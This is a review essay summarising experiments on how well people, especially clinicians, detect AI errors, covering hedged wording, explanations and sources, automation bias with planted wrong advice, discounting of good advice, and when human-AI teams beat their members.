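The same experiment varied whether an explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain. At first the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the two happened to match, which simulates a model that hedges when it has reason to. Both gaps narrowed considerably. Wording can therefore be a useful cue if it is made to match the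 model's confidence, but it can't be more informative than that confidence.

Zhu and colleagues found much less benefit from hedging. They reworded varying numbers of a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain. The improvement was usually below 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and hedging every answer worked about as well as hedging only the least confident ones. Their judges were AI models giving yes-or-no verdicts, and their questions were a random sample rather than spread evenly across confidence levels. Either difference might explain why the results conflict.

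The format of a warning also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting errors. Marking uncertainty on the relations an answer asserted led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the markings instead of checking the answer themselves.

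Better models may also make errors that are harder to spot. When Zhu and colleagues compared seven models, the most accurate tended to be among the hardest for AI judges to assess, mainly because the judges missed more of their wrong answers. One likely cause is training on human preferences, which can make wrong answers more polished. Another is that a strong model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, so those that remain are harder to see however the model explains them.

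### Explanations and sources

An explanation might help people reject a wrong answer by showing that the argument for it is weak. Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained itself, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI did so 87% of the time, and people with the AI's help reached 75%. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would have improved their results, even if it didn't help them tell when the AI was wrong.

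Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They asked 1,626 participants to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text or a short written argument.

Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people averaged 89% accuracy when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its choice. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's choice improved accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people usually judged correctly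 by themselves, so they could check the explanation against their own judgment.

Kim and colleagues measured the effects of explanations and sources separately. Each of 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an invented AI called Theta, which got half of them right. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What Theta provided | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
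|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources had the effect an overseer needs, raising agreement with right answers and lowering agreement with wrong ones.

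The best format still depends on how often the AI is right. If these agreement rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get 74% of questions right with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would be better only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Even those who clicked usually gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

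A citation is just another surface cue until someone opens it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* describes the same effect for fabricated references. Trust usually fell once people checked them.

Contradictions were also easy to overlook. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil. These explanations were short paragraphs that required no expertise to follow, yet participants agreed with the answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. With only three such questions, something else about them could have contributed to the difference.

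In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge whether facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals were correct. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an AI-written explanation of the answer.

People were similarly accurate overall with the full article (86%), the paragraphs (83%) and the explanation (81%), but they made very different kinds of mistake. The reported accuracy and acceptance rates imply that they caught about 74% of the errors with the full article and 81% with the paragraphs, but only 40% with the explanation. They also rejected about 9%, 16% and 2% of the right answers, respectively. The explanation group did well mainly because most answers were right and they accepted nearly everything.

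This was a hard test of explanations. The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it and explain whether it was correct. An AI that had looked for errors might have helped more. Reading the explanation was also quicker, at 25 seconds per correct judgment compared with 46 for the full article, and people with hundreds of answers to check may not have time to read full articles.

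### Noticing an error and acting on it

Noticing that an answer is probably wrong does little good if the person has nothing better to replace it with. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, but on the multiple-choice questions used by Steyvers and colleagues, it left three other options. When participants changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The model was right on about 50% of all the questions, so participants had picked out some of its weaker answers, but changing them still lowered accuracy. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers more accurate either.

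People can also accept an AI's wrong answer when they already have a better one. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, had students answer questions alone, consult ChatGPT and then give a final answer. They accepted 62.4% of its incorrect recommendations. Another group, who completed a brief reflection prompt before the final answer, accepted 39.7%. The prompt didn't lead students to reject the AI's advice indiscriminately. It may have helped them notice more errors, or made them more willing to act on doubts they already had.

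In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured separately whether people noticed an AI system's errors and whether they acted on what they noticed. The system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos alone. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of EduPanel's scores with false ones at least two points away from the originals.

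The experts' agreement ratings separated 26 planted errors from 80 correct outputs with an AUROC of 0.77. If a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as disagreement, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

The experts' own scores changed much less. They revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct output. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. This shouldn't count as a failure to act, because the experts had already given their own scores, and if a score was sound, they were right to keep it after seeing a planted error. In most workplaces, by contrast, the AI's answer stands unless someone objects, so an overseer who notices an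 error but does nothing has let it through.

We can use the earlier break-even condition to check whether the experts' detection would be good enough in that setting. It compares the share of bad cases a person overrides with the share of good ones, and here the ratio is 44% to 10%, or 4.4. We assume that the experts override every output they disagree with and no others, that each score is either right or wrong, and that all errors matter equally. For illustration, we also assume that an expert's replacement is right 80% of the time. The table shows what would then happen to 1,000 AI outputs.

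| AI outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors corrected | Right outputs overridden | Right outputs spoiled | Net change in right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 110 | 88 | 75 | 15 | +73 |
| 10% | 44 | 35 | 90 | 18 | +17 |
| 5% | 22 | 18 | 95 | 19 | −1 |
| 2% | 9 | 7 | 98 | 20 | −13 |

Errors made up about a quarter of the outputs in this analysis. At that rate, overriding the AI would improve overall accuracy even if the experts' replacements were right only 41% of the time. If the replacements are right 80% of the time, overriding improves accuracy only when the AI's error rate is above about 5.4%. Below that, the experts would do better to leave the AI's scores alone, or to override only when they disagree most strongly.

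The calculation assumes that people would catch the same share of errors however rare the errors were, which may be optimistic. The planted errors were also easier to catch than many real ones. If all the errors were only two points off, the experts would catch 29% of them and the break-even error rate would rise to about 8%.

Dong and colleagues also excluded planted errors that people could detect only with knowledge from outside the video. One video happened to contain such a mistake. It placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when replication happens before meiosis begins. EduPanel caught the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

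## Clinicians who follow wrong advice

The teaching experts missed the mistake about DNA because they didn't know the biology. Doctors usually know enough to judge advice about a scan or a patient, and they can examine the case themselves, so they should be among the overseers best able to reject a wrong answer. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians advice that contained deliberate errors.

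### Wrong suggestions about scans and diagnoses

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% right, and very experienced ones 45.5%. The images differed between the two cases, so these figures don't show how many of the 12 with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have graded correctly without advice. Harder images could explain part of the drop, but probably not all 35 to 60 points of it.

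A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did compare the same images with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from 30 readings, so the
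experiment is weak evidence that experts are immune to wrong advice, and it clearly affected the experts in the mammography experiment.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible diagnoses. Predictions from a standard AI, shown with explanations, raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, while those from a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points.

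The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states, according to The Hospitalist, a trade publication. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations gave no significant protection against the biased model, though they might have shown that it relied on the wrong features. With only nine cases, clinicians also had little chance to learn the pattern of its errors.

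### Advice in prose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors.

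AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare technology, reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice scored 14 points lower. The flawed-advice group's accuracy on the leading diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the flawed advice didn't affect people who never consulted the model, it lowered the reasoning scores of those who did by about 20 points.

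The trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice and had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from correct answers helping the first group.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured trust and behaviour separately. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel and gave each participant 21 short cases, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

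The clinicians accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half. They also failed to accept 112 of 680 correct ones, or 16.5%, including 26 for which they recorded no decision. Overall, they made the right decision 66% of the time. Rejecting everything would have been right 52% of the time, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Their trust ratings are consistent with this. After adjustment for other factors, trust in wrong recommendations was about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. This average difference doesn't establish that participants knowingly took wrong advice, because the same people might have distrusted the wrong recommendations they rejected and fully trusted the ones they accepted.

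### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Doctors can also learn that an AI is wrong from their patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians this opportunity in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

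The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. Physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment.

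| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices hid some of the evidence. They treated an average of 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only three untreated for comparison. Because the drug worked and more of these patients received it, about 65% of them recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who looked only at total recoveries would have thought the labels were right.

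Even a careful physician couldn't have ruled out some difference between the groups. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates would often differ by 14 points or more by chance alone. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the system was validated.

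The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. They left many patients untreated, and those patients recovered just as often as the treated ones, yet the ratings were almost the same as for the drug that worked. The physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, which was 70% in both experiments, and given little weight to the untreated patients. If so, they would have overrated the drug even without an AI. Neither experiment had a group without labels, so it's unclear how much of the overrating came from the AI.

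### Errors that nobody planted

Two studies used real AI systems and the errors they happened to make. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The researchers had trained the AI on one set of breast cancer images and used it on images from three sets. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

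Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of 560 readings with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side in agreement with it. In 29 readings, an expert who had been wrong without AI followed its correct advice and switched to the right side.

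This 7% is a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with the 50% among nurses. The share of wrong AI estimates that misled an expert must be higher. But experts whose first estimate was close to 25% might sometimes have crossed that threshold on a second look without any AI.

By the 25% rule, the AI made slightly more readings wrong than it corrected. But it also made the estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because advice can bring most estimates closer to the truth while moving a few to the wrong side of a threshold that matters for treatment.

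*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar mix of benefit and harm. Three breast radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and then read them again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught before and caught 16 that they had missed. They also correctly cleared 326 of the 379 healthy women, up from 255. They were more likely to drop a correct suspicion when the sign was subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than when it was more striking, such as small calcium deposits.

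### Why clinicians go along

One proposed cause is anchoring, in which an initial piece of information pulls a person's judgment towards it. Rosbach and colleagues measured this by treating the final estimate *F* as a weighted average of the expert's own estimate *I* and the AI's advice *A*:

*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

If *w* is 0, the expert ignores the advice, and if *w* is 1, the expert adopts it completely. When the researchers estimated the two weights separately, they got 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. Suppose an expert correctly puts a sample at 20% and the AI says 40%. With these weights, the final estimate is about 29%, which is on the wrong side of the line, so the expert makes a serious mistake despite giving the AI's estimate less weight than their own.

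Splitting the difference is often sensible, because the average of two estimates is usually better than either if they are about equally accurate and their errors are independent. Giving advice a weight near one half therefore doesn't by itself show bias. But the weight should fall sharply when the advice is poor. Rosbach and colleagues found that it did fall, though poor advice still shifted the experts' estimates.

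Early good performance might also make people more likely to accept later errors. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Choudhury and colleagues with four, but neither experiment included a group without these early successes. If they had been the main reason participants in the nurse study accepted wrong recommendations, the first error after them should have been especially likely to be accepted. Only 28 of 68 participants (41%) accepted it, which is below the average for wrong recommendations, though that error may have been easy to spot. The physicians in the drug experiments followed the AI's labels without first seeing it succeed, so early success isn't necessary for over-reliance.

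Time pressure is the only proposed cause that an experiment varied directly. Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Under the countdown, the weight experts gave the AI's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but they switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing that advice equally often, in 19 of 280 readings in each condition. The average error in those readings was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few readings and such widely scattered errors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

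None of these experiments varied workload. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown on one image is different from a long list of patients. Heavy use can also make people ignore a system. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the notifications kept coming.

Outside the laboratory, doctors also have a legal reason to agree with an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research in which mock jurors judged simulated malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged, and 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In another, involving a missed lung cancer, 78.7% did. In both cases, a smaller share of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

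A doctor who overrules a correct warning therefore seems to run a greater legal risk than one who makes the same mistake with the AI's support. This gives doctors a reason to follow up even warnings they think are false, for instance by ordering unnecessary scans. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against the doctor. The American Medical Association has called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Legal risk can't explain the laboratory results, because nobody could sue the participants over an experimental case, but it could make over-reliance worse in practice.

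A simpler possible explanation is that people defer when they have no better answer of their own. Less experienced readers followed wrong advice more in both the mammography and aneurysm experiments, and the pathologists' reliance on the AI fell with experience. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the software was wrong about whether a child had autism, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. The percentages imply only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Experienced people also differ from beginners in more than knowledge, so these comparisons can't show that ignorance is the cause.

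### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Requiring doctors to reach their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's may not stop them from following wrong advice. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) describes a pilot study in which 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, seeing its answer lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and the share of correct management plans by 29. On everyday cases where the AI was right, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%.

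So answering first didn't stop the doctors from abandoning good answers. It might still have helped somewhat, but we can't tell because the study had no group that saw the AI's answer first. An overseer also can't count on feeling unsure after being misled. The doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points after wrong advice, and the pathologists relied on the AI more in the readings where they felt more confident with its help.

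The evidence for a forced pause is better, but it comes mostly from outside medicine. The reflection prompt in Ren's experiment cut students' acceptance of wrong ChatGPT recommendations by more than a third. But the pathologists made as many harmful switches without a countdown as with one. The benefit may come from having to reconsider the answer rather than from having more time, though the two experiments differ too much for us to be sure.

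Training is the usual recommendation, but the ChatGPT trial shows that physicians can still follow wrong advice after a 20-hour course. AI-Rx concludes that over-reliance isn't an education problem. The trial can't support that conclusion, because every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done much worse.

Practice with feedback is another form of training. After every case, the participants in the nurse study learned whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost points accordingly. The gap between their trust in right and wrong recommendations still didn't detectably widen over the 21 cases. Longer practice might widen it, especially if the AI's errors followed a pattern that people could learn.

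All these remedies leave the wrong advice on the screen. Developers can also withhold advice that is likely to mislead, but then an algorithm has to recognise those cases.

### Whether planted errors distort the results

Many of these experiments used an AI that was wrong more often than any hospital would knowingly accept. Its advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammography cases and 52% of the nurse study's cases. The results therefore exaggerate the total harm to expect from a system that is seldom wrong, but they are a much better guide to how likely a clinician is to catch any particular error.

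Jabbour and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the overall effect on accuracy. Suppose standard predictions always raise accuracy by 4.4 points and biased ones always lower it by 11.3. The table shows the average effect for different mixtures of the two, and the same averages if biased predictions lowered accuracy by twice as much.

| Share of predictions that are biased | Average change in accuracy | Average change with double the harm |
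|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.5 points | −9.1 points |
| 25% | +0.5 points | −2.4 points |
| 10% | +2.8 points | +1.7 points |
| 5% | +3.6 points | +3.1 points |

The AI does more harm than good only if more than about 28% of its predictions are biased, or more than about 16% if the harm is doubled. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore make a useful system look harmful. But an average can hide a group of patients for whom the system is consistently wrong. If all the biased predictions are for that group, clinicians' accuracy for those patients still falls by 11.3 points, however small the group is.

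Rare errors may also be harder to catch. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared their radiologists, working without AI, with the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. The original radiologists were screening a normal population, in which cancer is rare. They caught 61% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 2% of the healthy women. In the study, where half of the cases had cancer, radiologists caught 81% and wrongly recalled 33%. The study's radiologists were different people and had less information about each patient, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. But if overseers respond to an AI's errors in the same way, they will object less often when errors are rare and miss a larger share of them.

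Laboratory participants may have other advantages too. They often know that they are in a study of AI advice, and some get feedback after every case, which doctors in a clinic rarely get. But those doctors have real patients to worry about and can order another test or ask a colleague.

Clinicians also appear to miss many errors in practice. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. This led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10% of cases.

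Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a more recent example from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians used a language model. Reviewers judged its recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8%). Of those 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final notes. That is slightly more than the nurses' 50%, even though harmful advice was far rarer in the clinics. The comparison is rough because the cases and clinicians differed and a recommendation in the notes didn't necessarily reach the patient.

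The clinics' results also show that a high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily leave patients worse off overall. In 118 visits, the reviewers found that an existing risk to the patient had been fully mitigated. A later randomized trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that its investigators attributed to the model.

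## Clinicians who discount good advice, and whether teams beat their members

Clinicians also reject correct advice, and this error is harder to see. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning makes the same mistake they would have made without an AI, so the only sign of harm is that the decision didn't improve.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both errors in 223 dermatologists. Each rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw an AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers told the dermatologists the AI was about 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five of the 24 pictures.

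| First answer and AI's advice | Cases | Effect on the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | 139 corrected (10.0%) |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | 82 spoiled (14.4%) |
| Both right | 2,853 | 6 spoiled |
| Both wrong | 546 | 3 corrected |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. If they had simply copied the AI every time, it would have been 79%.

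The dermatologists barely separated good advice from bad, whether measured by the results in the table or by how far their ratings moved. Bad advice seems more persuasive in the table, but Küper and colleagues found that ratings moved slightly further towards correct advice. The measures differ partly because ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a small shift could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The pictures with wrong advice also seem to have been harder, since the dermatologists' first answers were wrong on 49% of them and on 33% of the others.

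### How an ideal reader would use the advice

People can also pay attention to good advice and still use it badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

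The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to them, but didn't make the estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced the average error by 4%. Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy didn't significantly change these effects.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and harmed their performance when it gave a middling probability. More information can't make an ideal reader worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

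To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with a reader who follows Bayes' rule. It is easiest to state in odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal reader starts with the odds from their own reading and multiplies them by the strength of the AI's evidence. That strength is how many times more often the AI gives this output when the condition is present than when it is absent, among patients who look the same to the reader. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the researchers added a weight to each part:

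log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of AI's evidence) + *d* × log(reader's own odds)

For the ideal reader, both weights are 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own. As a result, when the AI's evidence should have led them to multiply the odds by six, they multiplied them by only about 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

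The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist puts the chance at 40% after looking at the image, and then sees that the AI gives 30%. The 30% is a reason for doubt, because if the patient were ill, the AI would probably have given an X-ray this suspicious a higher score. If, among patients with similar X-rays, such a score is half as common in the ill as in the healthy, the ideal estimate falls to 25%. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as independent instead sees the 30% as further support for the condition, because it is well above 10%. With the weights above, a radiologist who makes both mistakes goes up to about 50%.

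Discounting the AI could not have caused this by itself. A reader who only gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice can move a reader in the wrong direction, and Agarwal and colleagues classified 22.5% of readings as cases where it would. In those readings, the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell by 0.095 in the 25.1% of readings where their model predicted a benefit, and rose by 0.032 in the rest, where it made no firm prediction. Weighted by frequency, these changes nearly cancel out.

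The weights depend on the assumption that the radiologists' reported probabilities capture everything in their reading that overlaps with the AI's. The harm from middling predictions doesn't depend on this assumption, because the experiment measured that harm directly.

### Who gains from advice

If some clinicians use advice well and others badly, a hospital might want to offer an AI only to the first group. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to identify that group, using 140 of the same radiologists. On a 100-point scale of error, the AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Years of experience, specializing in chest images and having used AI before did not predict who would benefit.

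Radiologists' skill without AI didn't reliably predict how much AI helped them either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases for both can mislead because a radiologist who has an unlucky run without AI will probably do better next time, with or without help.

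The AI's own error mattered more. Radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the experts' figure, and rose by 16.8 points in the very few cases where the prediction was more than 80 points away.

Martin's analysis of all 227 radiologists in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) suggests that self-knowledge helps. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the AI. Each standard deviation of better calibration added about 0.5 percentage points, as much as the average gain across all the radiologists. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, once Martin controlled for calibration. It makes sense that people who know how often they are wrong are better at taking advice, but the evidence is fragile. The link with calibration was not statistically significant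 in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' sample, or when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration.

### When a team can beat both of its members

A clinician who gains from an AI may still do worse than the AI alone. Complementarity means the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. This requires that the two err on different cases and that someone can tell which of them is right.

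For yes-or-no decisions, we can write both conditions down. Let *u* be the share of cases that only the AI gets right, and *v* the share that only the person gets right. The person switches to the AI's answer in a share *s* of the first kind and a share *w* of the second. Then:

team accuracy − person's accuracy = *su* − *wv*

team accuracy − AI's accuracy = (1 − *w*)*v* − (1 − *s*)*u*

Complementarity requires both differences to be positive. If the AI is right whenever the person is, *v* is zero and the team can't beat the AI. If the person can't tell good advice from bad, *s* equals *w*, and the differences become *s*(*u* − *v*) and (1 − *s*)(*v* − *u*). These can't both be positive, so the team's accuracy always falls between the person's and the AI's.

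The dermatologists met the first condition easily. Only the AI was right in 26% of cases and only the dermatologist in 11%, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 90% of the time. But the dermatologists lacked the ability to choose. They resisted 86% of the AI's wrong advice but accepted its correct advice in only 10% of the cases where they needed it. To beat the AI while resisting as much wrong advice, they would have had to accept its correct advice in about 65% of those cases.

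*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23. The second result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger.

| | Team compared with the better of the two |
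|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |

The figure for creating content comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In identifying birds, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and together they were 69% accurate, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

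Another likely reason is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. If people generally discount advice, this does little harm when they are better at the task than the AI, but a lot when they are worse. Discounting can't explain why people working with the AI identified birds better than either did alone, so those participants must have had some ability to choose correctly between their own answers and the AI's.

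### What later reviews add

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. Teams scored 0.12 above the better partner in experiments with this feedback and 0.17 below in experiments without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

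The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers. Teams with explanations and feedback scored 0.30 above the better partner, while those with explanations alone scored 0.31 below. People plausibly need to find out when an explanation was misleading before they can learn from it. But none of the studies varied only feedback, and the feedback in the nurse experiment described earlier didn't detectably improve the nurses' trust.

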